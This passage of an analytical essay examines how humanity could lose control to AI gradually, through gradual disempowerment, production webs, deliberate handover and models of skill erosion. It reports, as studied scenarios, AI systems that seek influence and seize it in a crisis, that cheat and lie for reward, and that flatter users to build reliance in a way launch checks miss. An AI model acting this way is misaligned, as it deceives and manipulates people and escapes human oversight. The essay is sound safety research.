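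Kasirzadeh recognises much of this and calls for computer simulations and research into early warning signals. *WolfSociety* (2026) is a small example of such a simulation. It models artificial financial societies over 30 days and estimates the share of harmful agents at which the chance of collapse first reaches 50%. A society counts as collapsed if harmful behaviour spreads widely and, in addition, prices are severely distorted or liquidity runs short. These cut-offs apply only inside the simulator and are not meant for regulators. A simulation of the whole world would need a similar definition of collapse, along with estimates of how distrust affects riots and how riots affect repairs.

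Early warning may be difficult even with good data. Finance is one of the most closely measured parts of society, yet Bernanke says standard market indicators gave little warning of how abruptly conditions would deteriorate in the financial crisis.

But people can measure a system's resilience without predicting what would trigger a collapse. Vredenburgh points to stress tests, which central banks have used more widely since the 2008 financial crisis to assess whether each bank would survive an imaginary shock, such as a sharp fall in house prices. When the Federal Reserve ran such tests in 2009, it also found that many banks could not produce timely, accurate figures on how much they stood to lose if their trading partners failed. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. A hospital might start by switching off its AI systems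 for a day, with plenty of extra staff on hand, and counting the tasks that nobody remembers how to do.

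## How could human influence drain away without a collapse?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seeking power or any sudden advance in AI. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing whatever worked best for them at the time.

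Kasirzadeh's world of 2040 collapses because its institutions have become fragile. Under gradual disempowerment, institutions could become stronger, with less crime and higher tax revenue, while needing people less and less. The process needs no trigger because no institution has to fail, and a stress test like those used on banks might not detect a problem.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also always needed people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence may matter more. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it. They all therefore have to keep enough people healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate.

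In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. So most of what people produce is for other people, who can afford to buy it because they are paid for their own work. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people's wages would disappear. Unless governments redistributed income, companies would then have less reason to make what people want.

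Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each took over a narrow range of tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate. AI could do both, as well as any new jobs people moved on to.

Companies that foresaw this would still find it hard to hold back from handing decisions to AI. Suppose one shipping company lets AI choose its routes, suppliers and prices, which takes seconds, while its rival has managers approve every choice, which takes a day. Unless the managers' choices are much better, the rival loses customers until it copies the first company or closes. Countries face similar pressure from other countries' armies and economies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries held back, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence.

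People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop teaching those skills. Skilled workers can therefore start to become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them, which makes employers depend more on AI.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on a Harvard lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said that if people who think AI will inevitably displace humans had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. That is a fair point against confident timetables, but employment may be a poor early sign of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

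### What oil money does to a government

The closest thing to a real example is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than taxes. Governments that need taxes, educated workers and loyal soldiers have historically had reasons to offer schooling and political rights. According to Kulveit and colleagues, oil money weakens those reasons. Citizens who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

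A government that gets $9 billion of its $10 billion budget from taxes on wages would lose $4.5 billion if a strike halved wages for a year, so it would have to negotiate. If the $9 billion came from oil and only $1 billion from wages, the same strike would cost it $500 million, or 5% of its budget. As long as the oil workers kept working, it could wait for the strikers to run out of money. The oil-funded government also has less reason to build schools, because it would recover little of their cost by taxing the pupils' higher future wages.

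A government could come to rely on taxes from AI companies the way an oil state relies on oil revenue, and its people could have even less influence. An oil state still needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and put down protests, and if enough of them refuse, the government can fall. AI systems doing this work might not refuse, and might also help the government stop protests before they start. Oil prices also fall from time to time, and then a government may need its taxpayers again.

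Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and is still one, though it also taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are there first, and many countries already have elections and independent courts. But Norwegians staff Norway's courts, police and ministries, and the worry is that AI would replace those people as well.

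### Richer people with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, but they have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous.

Say an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending accounts for 70 of them. The economy then grows twentyfold to 2,000 units, mostly by building data centres and power plants for AI systems, while people's spending triples to 210. People are three times as rich, but their share of the economy has dropped from 70% to about 10%.

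The same thing could happen in culture and politics. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but the politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean.

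Relative disempowerment does not have to become absolute, but it leaves people with few ways to prevent that. In the example, people can eat well as long as nobody wants their farmland for data centres, but AI-run companies have more than eight times as much money to bid for it. Companies might also stop making expensive things that only people need, even while entertainment became cheap and plentiful.

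### Could one institution rescue another?

Voters could respond by making the government tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might help the economy, but think it would shift the burden onto the state. People who used to support the government with their taxes would depend on it for their income, giving it leverage over them just as they were losing influence over it.

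Other remedies have similar problems. A government that protected people from manipulative AI-made media would gain power over what they read and watch. Giving citizens more direct control of the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever the media had persuaded them to believe.

Losses can also spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. But doctors, lawyers and voters in many countries eventually forced the industry to accept strict regulation. They could do so partly because governments still depended on people like them.

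### Who would be in charge?

It is less clear who, or what, would gain the influence that most people lost. If AI systems reported honestly to AI companies' shareholders and obeyed them, power would pass from most people to a few owners. That could be dreadful, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's terms, because humans would still make the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee them closely. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owning property is not always enough to keep power, but it is weak evidence that shareholders would lose power to machines, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

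Ball gives a better reason in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an OpenAI essay in which he speaks only for himself. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to give up control. Any one owner could presumably take back control, but would lose business to the others. If they could enforce an agreement to do it together, each would lose much less.

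*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, describes where this kind of competition could lead. In its scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate their operations to become faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually the companies form a closed loop, or "production web". For example, a mine might sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a builder of data centres, which sells computing power to the mine.

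These companies don't need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. In the scenario, people fail to agree on when to slow the process down, and the companies eventually become harmful. Critch later gave a very high personal estimate, a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war.

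### Does the slide have a tipping point?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", but they don't say when, and they believe people can still intervene. They list the location of any thresholds or tipping points as an open research question, along with how to measure the influence people have left. Feedback between institutions doesn't show that a threshold exists, because it can speed up a decline without creating one. Researchers use mathematical models of delegation to try to work out when feedback does create a threshold.

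In the production web, the obvious candidate for a point of no return is the moment when the loop closes, meaning that no company needs anything only people can provide. Until then, people can threaten to withhold what a company still needs from them. But the loop would probably close in stages. A mine might need human technicians twice a year, then once in five years, and nobody could be sure which visit was the last that gave people any leverage.

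Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects AI to improve until it reaches a tipping point, where people who make their own decisions get worse results than people who let AI decide. Relying on human judgment would then no longer make sense. Institutions would come to prefer AI's decisions, and people would lose the skill of deciding through lack of practice. Krook compares this to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own best interests. All of humanity would be in that position, even though the AI was trying to serve people's best interests.

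Krook's tipping point is the time when delegation becomes the sensible choice. It comes earlier than a point of no return, because people would still have their skills and could take decisions back if they accepted worse results. Different kinds of decisions could also reach it at different times. AI might choose better investments than most people years before it gave better advice on whom to marry. Society could pass thousands of these small tipping points, and the overall loss of influence would look smooth.

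Krook assumes that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy. Many people already let doctors and pension managers make important decisions for them and don't feel worse off. But they can change their doctor, whereas under Krook's conservatorship they would have no better decision-maker to switch to.

### How a slow loss could end suddenly

A slow loss of influence could also lead to an abrupt one. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow decline in human influence and a breakdown that could follow it.

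This gradual loss happens because some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it helps most with goals that people can measure quickly. A police force that relied on it might make people safer at first and later discover that hiding its failures and suppressing complaints improved the figures more. People could correct the measurements for a while. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections too, and would have to judge that AI by yet another measurement.

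Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Most people would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. His claim is about what people would recognise, so there could still be a point of no return that nobody noticed or could agree on.

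The breakdown involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that seeks influence has a strong incentive to perform well. If developers favour systems that seem nice, they may end up with systems that are good at seeming nice. This was conjecture in 2019, but there is now some related evidence. Christiano and Wiblin report that AI models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalising them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Seeking high scores is different from seeking influence, but developers would face the same difficulty in training away influence-seeking.

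At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one would fail badly (an automated company might steal its customers' money), and people would deal with it. If they handled these small failures well, they might never experience a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to address the larger risk.

Meanwhile, society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. While people could still recover, a system that misbehaved would probably lose its influence, but once they couldn't, it may gain more by seizing influence in the chaos than by cooperating. Some shock would then set off a few failures, which would push other systems into conditions they never met in training, and those systems would fail too.

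In this story, people's inability to recover helps cause the disaster. Christiano therefore expects it to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible. Suppose people's chance of recovery declines slowly over decades but also dips during each war and rises again afterwards. Systems waiting for people to become helpless might get their opportunity in a war, ten years before the slow decline alone would have given them one. So people could lose control abruptly even if their chance of recovery had no threshold in peacetime.

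Capable AI systems would still be there, as they would after a takeover, so the breakdown would be harder to recover from than the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. It might not involve visible destruction. For example, generals could give an order one day and find that their automated army ignored it, and any attempt to deal with the problem might depend on the same army.

This scenario requires many systems to seek influence and to stop cooperating at roughly the right time. If a few moved too early, people would be warned. In 2019, Christiano thought failure would probably look more like this scenario than like a surprise attack by one powerful system, but he added that fast progress would make a surprise attack more likely. By 2026, he was most worried about a fast takeover.

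Some writers use the term "disempowerment spiral" for any process in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to that same threat. A criminal gang does this, for example, when it intimidates witnesses and bribes the police. The threat can weaken people's ability to understand what is happening, agree on a response or carry it out. AI could weaken all three if people got their news from it, conducted their politics through it and needed it to run their government.

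People can rarely tell exactly when a spiral like this passes a point of no return, and there can be more than one, each for a different degree of lasting damage. For instance, a city might lose its last chance to get rid of a gang but still be able to keep it out of the schools. Some spirals also stop, as when a gang becomes so violent that the public supports a crackdown. Some critics of gradual disempowerment expect a similar backlash against AI.

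### Handing over control on purpose

A third route is that people could deliberately give control to AI. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this would probably happen on an identifiable date. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people who could still change their minds would not have lost control, so whether this counted as a loss of control would depend largely on whether they kept a way to cancel the arrangement.

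In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing authority to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, describes a view common among some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude. They think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

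Mills also quoted remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He sees a need for limits on tasks too, especially when AI helps to build the next generation of AI. Axios stood by its report.

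Rival executives also defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control "a terrible sales pitch". Elon Musk, by contrast, predicts that superintelligent AI will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

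Outsiders disagree about how much to believe Amodei's disavowal of AI handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

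Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Ball, who rejects the idea himself, says it is widespread because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who called permanent rule by AI "not my preferred outcome". The employee saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone might die.

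Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear enough for a car, but governing also consists of tasks, such as drafting a bill, forecasting its effects, answering objections to it and checking that officials carry it out. AI could do each of these entirely while elected politicians took every formal decision. Amodei could then truthfully say that AI was not governing, while Kulveit and colleagues would call the same arrangement relative disempowerment.

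Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but don't have a better one. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful and suggests people could stay in control by using AI systems they trust to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. But Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present path. His approach would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

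## When does gradual change produce a sharp threshold?

Gradual change produces a sharp threshold when it causes enough further change in the same direction. Suppose people hand a little more work to AI each year and lose a little skill as a result. If nothing else happens, the loss of skill is as gradual as the handover. But if losing skill makes them hand over more work, which in turn makes them lose more skill, the loss can keep accelerating on its own.

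Most feedback is too weak to produce a sharp threshold and only makes a change bigger. Suppose that whenever 100 passengers give up on a town's buses, the lost fares lead to service cuts that drive away another 50. Those 50 lead to the loss of 25 more, and so on, until the total reaches 200. The feedback has doubled the loss, but the buses are still running. If every 100 lost passengers instead lead to the loss of another 120, each round is bigger than the last, and soon hardly anyone is left.

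### How a bus service can have two stable states

Suppose the fares from 1,000 passengers a day pay for a bus every ten minutes, and that service attracts 1,000 passengers a day. Ridership might fall to 900 in a wet week, but it would soon recover, so this state is stable. The same town could also have a second stable state, in which 100 passengers a day pay for two buses a day and that service attracts 100 passengers, which could go on for years.

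In between, at 400 passengers, fares might pay for exactly the service that attracts 400, but this balance is unstable. With 410 passengers, the service improves a little, more people use it, and the number climbs to 1,000. With 390, it falls to 100. The starting points that lead to an outcome make up its basin, and 400 is the basin boundary.

The town can end up below the boundary in two ways. A long strike could cut the number of passengers from 1,000 to 350 all at once. Or petrol could slowly get cheaper, so that the busy service shrinks to 900 passengers and then 700, while the minimum it needs to sustain itself rises from 400 to 500 and then 650. When the two numbers meet, the busy state no longer exists. The next penny off the price of petrol then sends the service down to 100 passengers, although each earlier penny reduced the number only slightly.

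Putting the penny back on petrol doesn't bring the passengers back, because there are now only two buses a day. Petrol might have to double in price before people would put up with so few. Mathematicians call this hysteresis, which means that the threshold for reversing a change differs from the threshold that triggered it. The loss is still reversible, since the council could pay for frequent buses until the passengers returned.

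### The same skill model with and without feedback

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one person who repeatedly does similar tasks and delegates some of them to AI. The person's skill, s, ranges from 0 to 1, and delegation, p, is the share of tasks that go to AI. Practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay. The parameter d sets the strength of the decay.

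If p never changes, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts:

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + dp)

With d = 2, someone who delegates 10% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82. At 30% it is 0.54, and at 50% it is 0.33. Skill falls as delegation rises, but it doesn't suddenly collapse at any level. There is no hysteresis either, because a person who goes back from 50% to 10% eventually gets back to 0.82.

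Huang and Vishnoi then let delegation respond to results. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. If a is the AI's skill, the rates of change are

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − dps]

dp/dt = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The first square bracket contains learning from practice minus skill decay. The second contains the person's average error minus the AI's. The factors in front keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1, and k sets how quickly habits change.

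Suppose an AI and a person both have a skill of 0.5. If the person delegates 30% of tasks, practice adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the first bracket and decay subtracts 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. The person's skill rises, so they start to do better than the AI, delegate less and get more practice, until they have full skill and delegate nothing. If they delegate 40%, practice adds only 0.30 and decay subtracts 0.40. Their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, and they end up delegating everything. The dividing point is delegating one third of tasks, where practice and decay cancel out.

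That point lies on a basin boundary that runs through every level of skill. The less skilled people are, the less they can delegate without crossing it, so beginners are the most at risk.

Better AI lowers the limit on how much a person can delegate and still recover. With an AI skill of 0.8, the dividing point is a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of one ninth. For a person with a skill of 0.5, the limit is one ninth or lower. Someone at that level who delegated 30% would have recovered with the weaker AI, but if the AI improved overnight, they would become dependent over time without having changed their habits.

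Huang and Vishnoi deliberately keep the model simple and offer it as a guide to what behaviour is possible, not as a calibrated account of real people. Its two outcomes are implausibly extreme. For example, if people learn something by studying the AI's answers, the bad outcome leaves them with some skill instead of none. That version still has two separate outcomes, as do versions with several skills or noisy feedback.

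A person who crossed the boundary could still regain full skill from any level above zero if they stopped delegating, though it would take longer from a lower level. By the model's equations, reaching 0.5 from a skill of 0.05 takes about five times as long as from 0.4. Like the end of the spit in the rowing-boat example, the boundary shows where people will drift if they do nothing. Even in a model with a sharp threshold, deliberate recovery can get harder gradually.

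### Why the results look good

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that AI can improve people's results in the short run but leave them with worse results later than if they had never used it. This happens to everyone in the model who starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates some of their work. Without AI, practice would eventually make them more skilled than the AI, and from then on they would have done every delegated task better themselves. The shortfall fades for people on the safe side of the boundary as they stop delegating, but it lasts for the others.

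Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average error of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone, so the AI helps. In the solution to the equations with d = 2 and k = 3, their skill first rises to about 0.43, then falls towards zero. By the time it peaks, practice alone would have raised it to about 0.6.

This person might never notice a problem. Their average error stays below its first-day level of 0.33 and ends at 0.25, the same as the AI's. They do worse than they would have if they had practised, but nobody can observe how they would have done.

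The loss can go unnoticed for longer when the AI is better. A person who starts at a skill of 0.4 and works alone takes about seven times as long to reach 0.8 as to reach 0.5, so an AI at 0.8 can keep looking like the better choice for much longer than one at 0.5.

The proof depends on the assumption that practice would eventually make anyone better than the AI. That is reasonable for a schoolchild with a mediocre chatbot, but at some tasks no amount of practice would let a person catch up with today's AI. Delegating those tasks may never lead to worse results, in which case people would lose only their independence, and measures of output would not show the loss.

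### How a temporary discount could have lasting effects

People also decide whether to use AI by watching one another. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. People gain skill when they work without AI and lose it when they use AI. Crowding slows adoption in the model, because AI-assisted work becomes more alike as more people use AI, so each piece is worth less.

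The benefit of AI is measured on a scale where an expert working alone earns 1. As the benefit slowly rises, few people use AI until it reaches 0.925, and then almost everyone switches. If the benefit falls again, they don't switch back until it drops to 0.325. At 0.6, either few people or almost everyone could be using AI, depending on the population's history.

A strong enough brake removes the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, two stable states are possible only if

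f − c > 8m

Here f is the earnings a person working alone loses when their skill decays completely, c is how much crowding reduces the value of AI-assisted work when everyone uses AI, and m is how often people switch for no particular reason. In the example, f is 1, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002, so the condition holds easily. If c were above 0.984, adoption would rise and fall smoothly. More varied AI output would reduce the effect of crowding, so an improvement that most users would welcome could make dependence harder to reverse.

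These figures assume that people who work alone are only as skilled as the average, but they get more practice. When Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill, and skills adjust about as fast as people switch, adoption jumps up at 0.96 and back down at 0.79. This gap is less than a third as wide as before, because some people still do impressive work without AI and others copy them. If people stick to one way of working for nearly three times as long as skills take to adjust, the gap closes and the threshold disappears. But the population may then split into experts and people who can do very little alone.

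Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a closely related model to test how long a temporary advantage must last to change a population permanently. At first, few people use AI and its benefit is 0.6. The benefit then doubles to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, before returning to 0.6. If the boost is short, people go back to working alone, but if it lasts more than about 16 units of time, most keep relying on AI after it ends. That is roughly four months if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week.

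Whether such a population can return depends on how fast people relearn, because those who give up AI start with almost no skill and have to win others over before they go back to it themselves. In the simplest version of Lambiotte's model, they can do this only if the benefit of AI falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast. Faster forgetting doesn't change either figure, but it lowers the share of people using AI at which a population tips. At a benefit of 0.6, doubling the speed of forgetting lowers that share from 59% to 48%.

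Average skill and the level of AI use aren't enough to predict whether a population will go back to working without AI. Imagine two towns of 10,000 people, each with 7,000 AI users and 6,000 experts. In Ashford, all 3,000 people who work without AI are experts, along with 3,000 of the AI users. In Burton, only 600 of those who work without AI are experts, and the other 5,400 experts use it. By Lambiotte's estimate of the boundary, Ashford goes back to working without AI, while everyone in Burton ends up using it. The outcomes differ because experts who use AI are losing their skill, so each contributes only about a third as much to a return as an expert who works without AI.

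### Is there a cliff at 85% of expert ability?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put a number on the threshold. They argue that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. In the same letters as before, their equations are

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = γ(a − s)p(1 − p) + δp(1 − p)p̄

The first equation is again practice minus forgetting, at rates α and β. The small number ε lets people with no skill begin to learn. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when the average level of delegation, p̄, is higher. γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

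Park and colleagues simulate 100 people for 200 steps, with some random variation and an AI that is unavailable 5% of the time. Human capability stays above 0.80 when the AI's capability is below 0.80. Human capability is 0.59 when the AI's is 0.85, 0.16 when the AI's is 0.90, and 0.05 when the AI's is 0.95.

Compulsory practice reduces the loss of capability. With the AI at 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks themselves leaves their capability at 0.31 instead of 0.16. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but the simulated people started at about 0.8, so they still lose most of what they had. Keeping them above 0.5 takes 40% practice. Unreliable AI has a similar effect, because people have to do the work whenever it fails.

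The 0.85 figure is much less secure than the general idea. Without random variation, the equations have no threshold at 0.85, and a highly skilled population that delegates almost nothing stays that way until the AI's capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues say the difference arises because random variation pushes people across the basin boundary early.

That may be part of the explanation, but the starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. An AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them, so they start delegating more straight away. In the version without random variation, people who begin at 0.95, delegating 2% of tasks, keep nearly all their capability with any AI below 1. The sharp threshold at 0.85 may therefore result as much from the simulation's starting values as from anything about AI.

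The evidence from real people doesn't locate a sharp threshold either. Park and colleagues fit the rate of forgetting to studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but they adjust one number to match one measured decline for each group, so the fit can't fail. They also match mathematics scores from 15 countries over two decades, which is a more serious test. However, they treat each country's internet use as given, so delegation can't respond to lost skill. Without that feedback, the model can't have two stable states. A good match therefore supports the idea that skills decay, but not the existence of a threshold. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence bears on the rates of decay and that the threshold is still a hypothesis.

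By Park and colleagues' own table, AI passed the threshold in March 2023. The table compares AI models with human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averages 0.86, and the newest model, from April 2025, is at 0.96. Perhaps a slow collapse is already under way, since nobody knows how many years a step of the simulation represents. It seems more likely that exam scores are a poor measure of the AI capability in the equations. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to run a law firm, and Park and colleagues say that their scores may overestimate real competence.

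They also overstate how hard it would be to recover. They estimate that people with no capability would need about 2,000 units of time to get back to 0.5, even with all AI removed. Their own equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up once people know something. That is less than half the length of a simulation. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating.

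### When people follow advice more each time

Feedback can also make a loss hard to limit even when the loss itself has no threshold. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. People are free to ignore the advice, but they may follow it more as they get used to it, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

Let r be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

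(1 − f)r + g(1 − r)

where g is how much the latest message builds reliance and f is how quickly reliance fades. If g is 0.01 and nothing fades, someone who starts by ignoring the AI follows 63% of its advice after 100 rounds and 95% after 300. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it levels off at 50%. Both curves are smooth.

The sharp change is in the AI's best strategy, which can change when an interaction gets slightly longer. Oberman assumes that the AI's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it give higher ratings. In the worked example, a flattering message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less useful, and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Without discounting, the gains would make up for the loss after ten later rounds. If each round counts for 5% less than the one before, it takes longer. In an interaction of 15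 rounds, the gains add up to 0.097, which is less than the loss, but in one of 16 rounds they add up to 0.102, so the AI does better by sending the message.

A safety check at launch would miss this. Suppose an inspector confirms that users ignore the AI on the first day, and requires that no message shift a person's behaviour more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes because none could exceed that amount, but reliance still grows. With the same discounting and no limit on the length of the relationship, the best strategy is to build reliance until people follow about 47% of the advice. If each round counts for only 1% less than the last, the figure is about 90%, though the inspector would have found the same thing in both cases.

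Oberman proves more generally that first-day reliance alone can't establish any limit on the eventual loss, except the trivial one that people can't lose more than everything. The inspector would also need to know how far ahead the AI plans. Capping reliance in a way the AI can't influence would protect what people can still secure for themselves, and wiping the AI's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance. Neither measure would undo decisions people had already made on its advice.

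These results describe the best possible strategy for earning approval, which training may not find. In this model, an AI whose training rewarded only single answers would have no incentive to build reliance. The model also leaves out skill loss and people who treat advice as information but make their own plans. Adding skill loss would probably make matters worse, because wiping an AI's memory doesn't restore skills people have lost, such as a driver's sense of direction.

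### From one person's skill to a civilisation's control

These models describe individuals or populations, and none of them includes a government. Drawing conclusions about control from models of skill is therefore a large step. Few people in rich countries could grow enough food to live on, but their governments can still change farming policy. A country might keep control of its power grid with a few hundred good engineers, even if average skill were close to zero. It could also lack control despite having thousands of skilled engineers, if they had no legal way to take over from the AI.

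Different professions could reach their thresholds at different times, as with Krook's tipping points, so the total loss might still look smooth. Differences between people also smooth the loss in the models. Park and colleagues find that their equations for identical people predict a greater loss of capability than simulations in which people vary.

A sharp threshold for society would need losses in one profession to cause losses in others. For example, if junior accountants let AI do the bookkeeping, there may be nobody to train as auditors ten years later, and then regulators can't hire people who can recognize false accounts. As with the bus passengers, the damage spreads and then stops if each profession that becomes dependent on AI makes fewer than one other dependent on average, but if the average is more than one, most professions could become dependent within a short time. Nobody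 has measured this average, and it could change as AI improves.

Society also has feedbacks that a single person lacks. It can train new people after the old ones have forgotten, as long as it still has teachers. Governments can pay for skills that no employer wants, and voters can react against AI when it fails. Like crowding, these feedbacks slow the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe loops that speed it up, such as companies spending the profits of automation on lobbying for more of it. Showing that a civilisation has a threshold would require showing that the loops that speed up the change outweigh the feedbacks that slow it, which a model of how one person's skill decays can't do.

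Oberman similarly argues that a limit on reliance works as a safeguard within a single relationship between a person and an AI, and only if the limit comes from outside that relationship. An institution could set a limit for its users, but its staff would be users too. If they asked the AI where to set it, the limit would no longer come from outside.

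## Could recovery become impossible at no identifiable moment?

Toby Ord's account of existential catastrophe seems to rule this out. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord writes that any real existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". If so, a gradual loss of control either contains such a moment or is not an existential catastrophe.

The claim follows from how Ord uses the word "catastrophe". In the sentence before it, he explains that he uses the word in its usual sense of a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. He has not surveyed the ways a civilisation could fail and found a decisive moment in each. Someone who calls a combination of events a catastrophe can therefore reject the claim without disagreeing with Ord about any fact.

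Ord's "decisive moment" can pass without violence, and even without anyone noticing. *The Precipice*, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, says that people today could all but lock in a climate disaster that arrives much later. The existential catastrophe would then be happening now, while humanity's potential is being destroyed. Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years likewise date each catastrophe by its point of no return. He also counts cases as existential catastrophes when a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the thresholds vague. His decisive moment could therefore occur on the accumulative pathway as well as the decisive one.

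Ord also thinks that merely locking in the present state of civilisation could be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer straight away but may lose a great deal in the long term. The comparison fits a gradual loss better than a decisive moment. A child can catch up after missing one year of school, but probably not after missing ten. If the parents put off the decision each year, it would be hard to say in which year the child lost the chance to catch up.

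### Fifty losses of 5%

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

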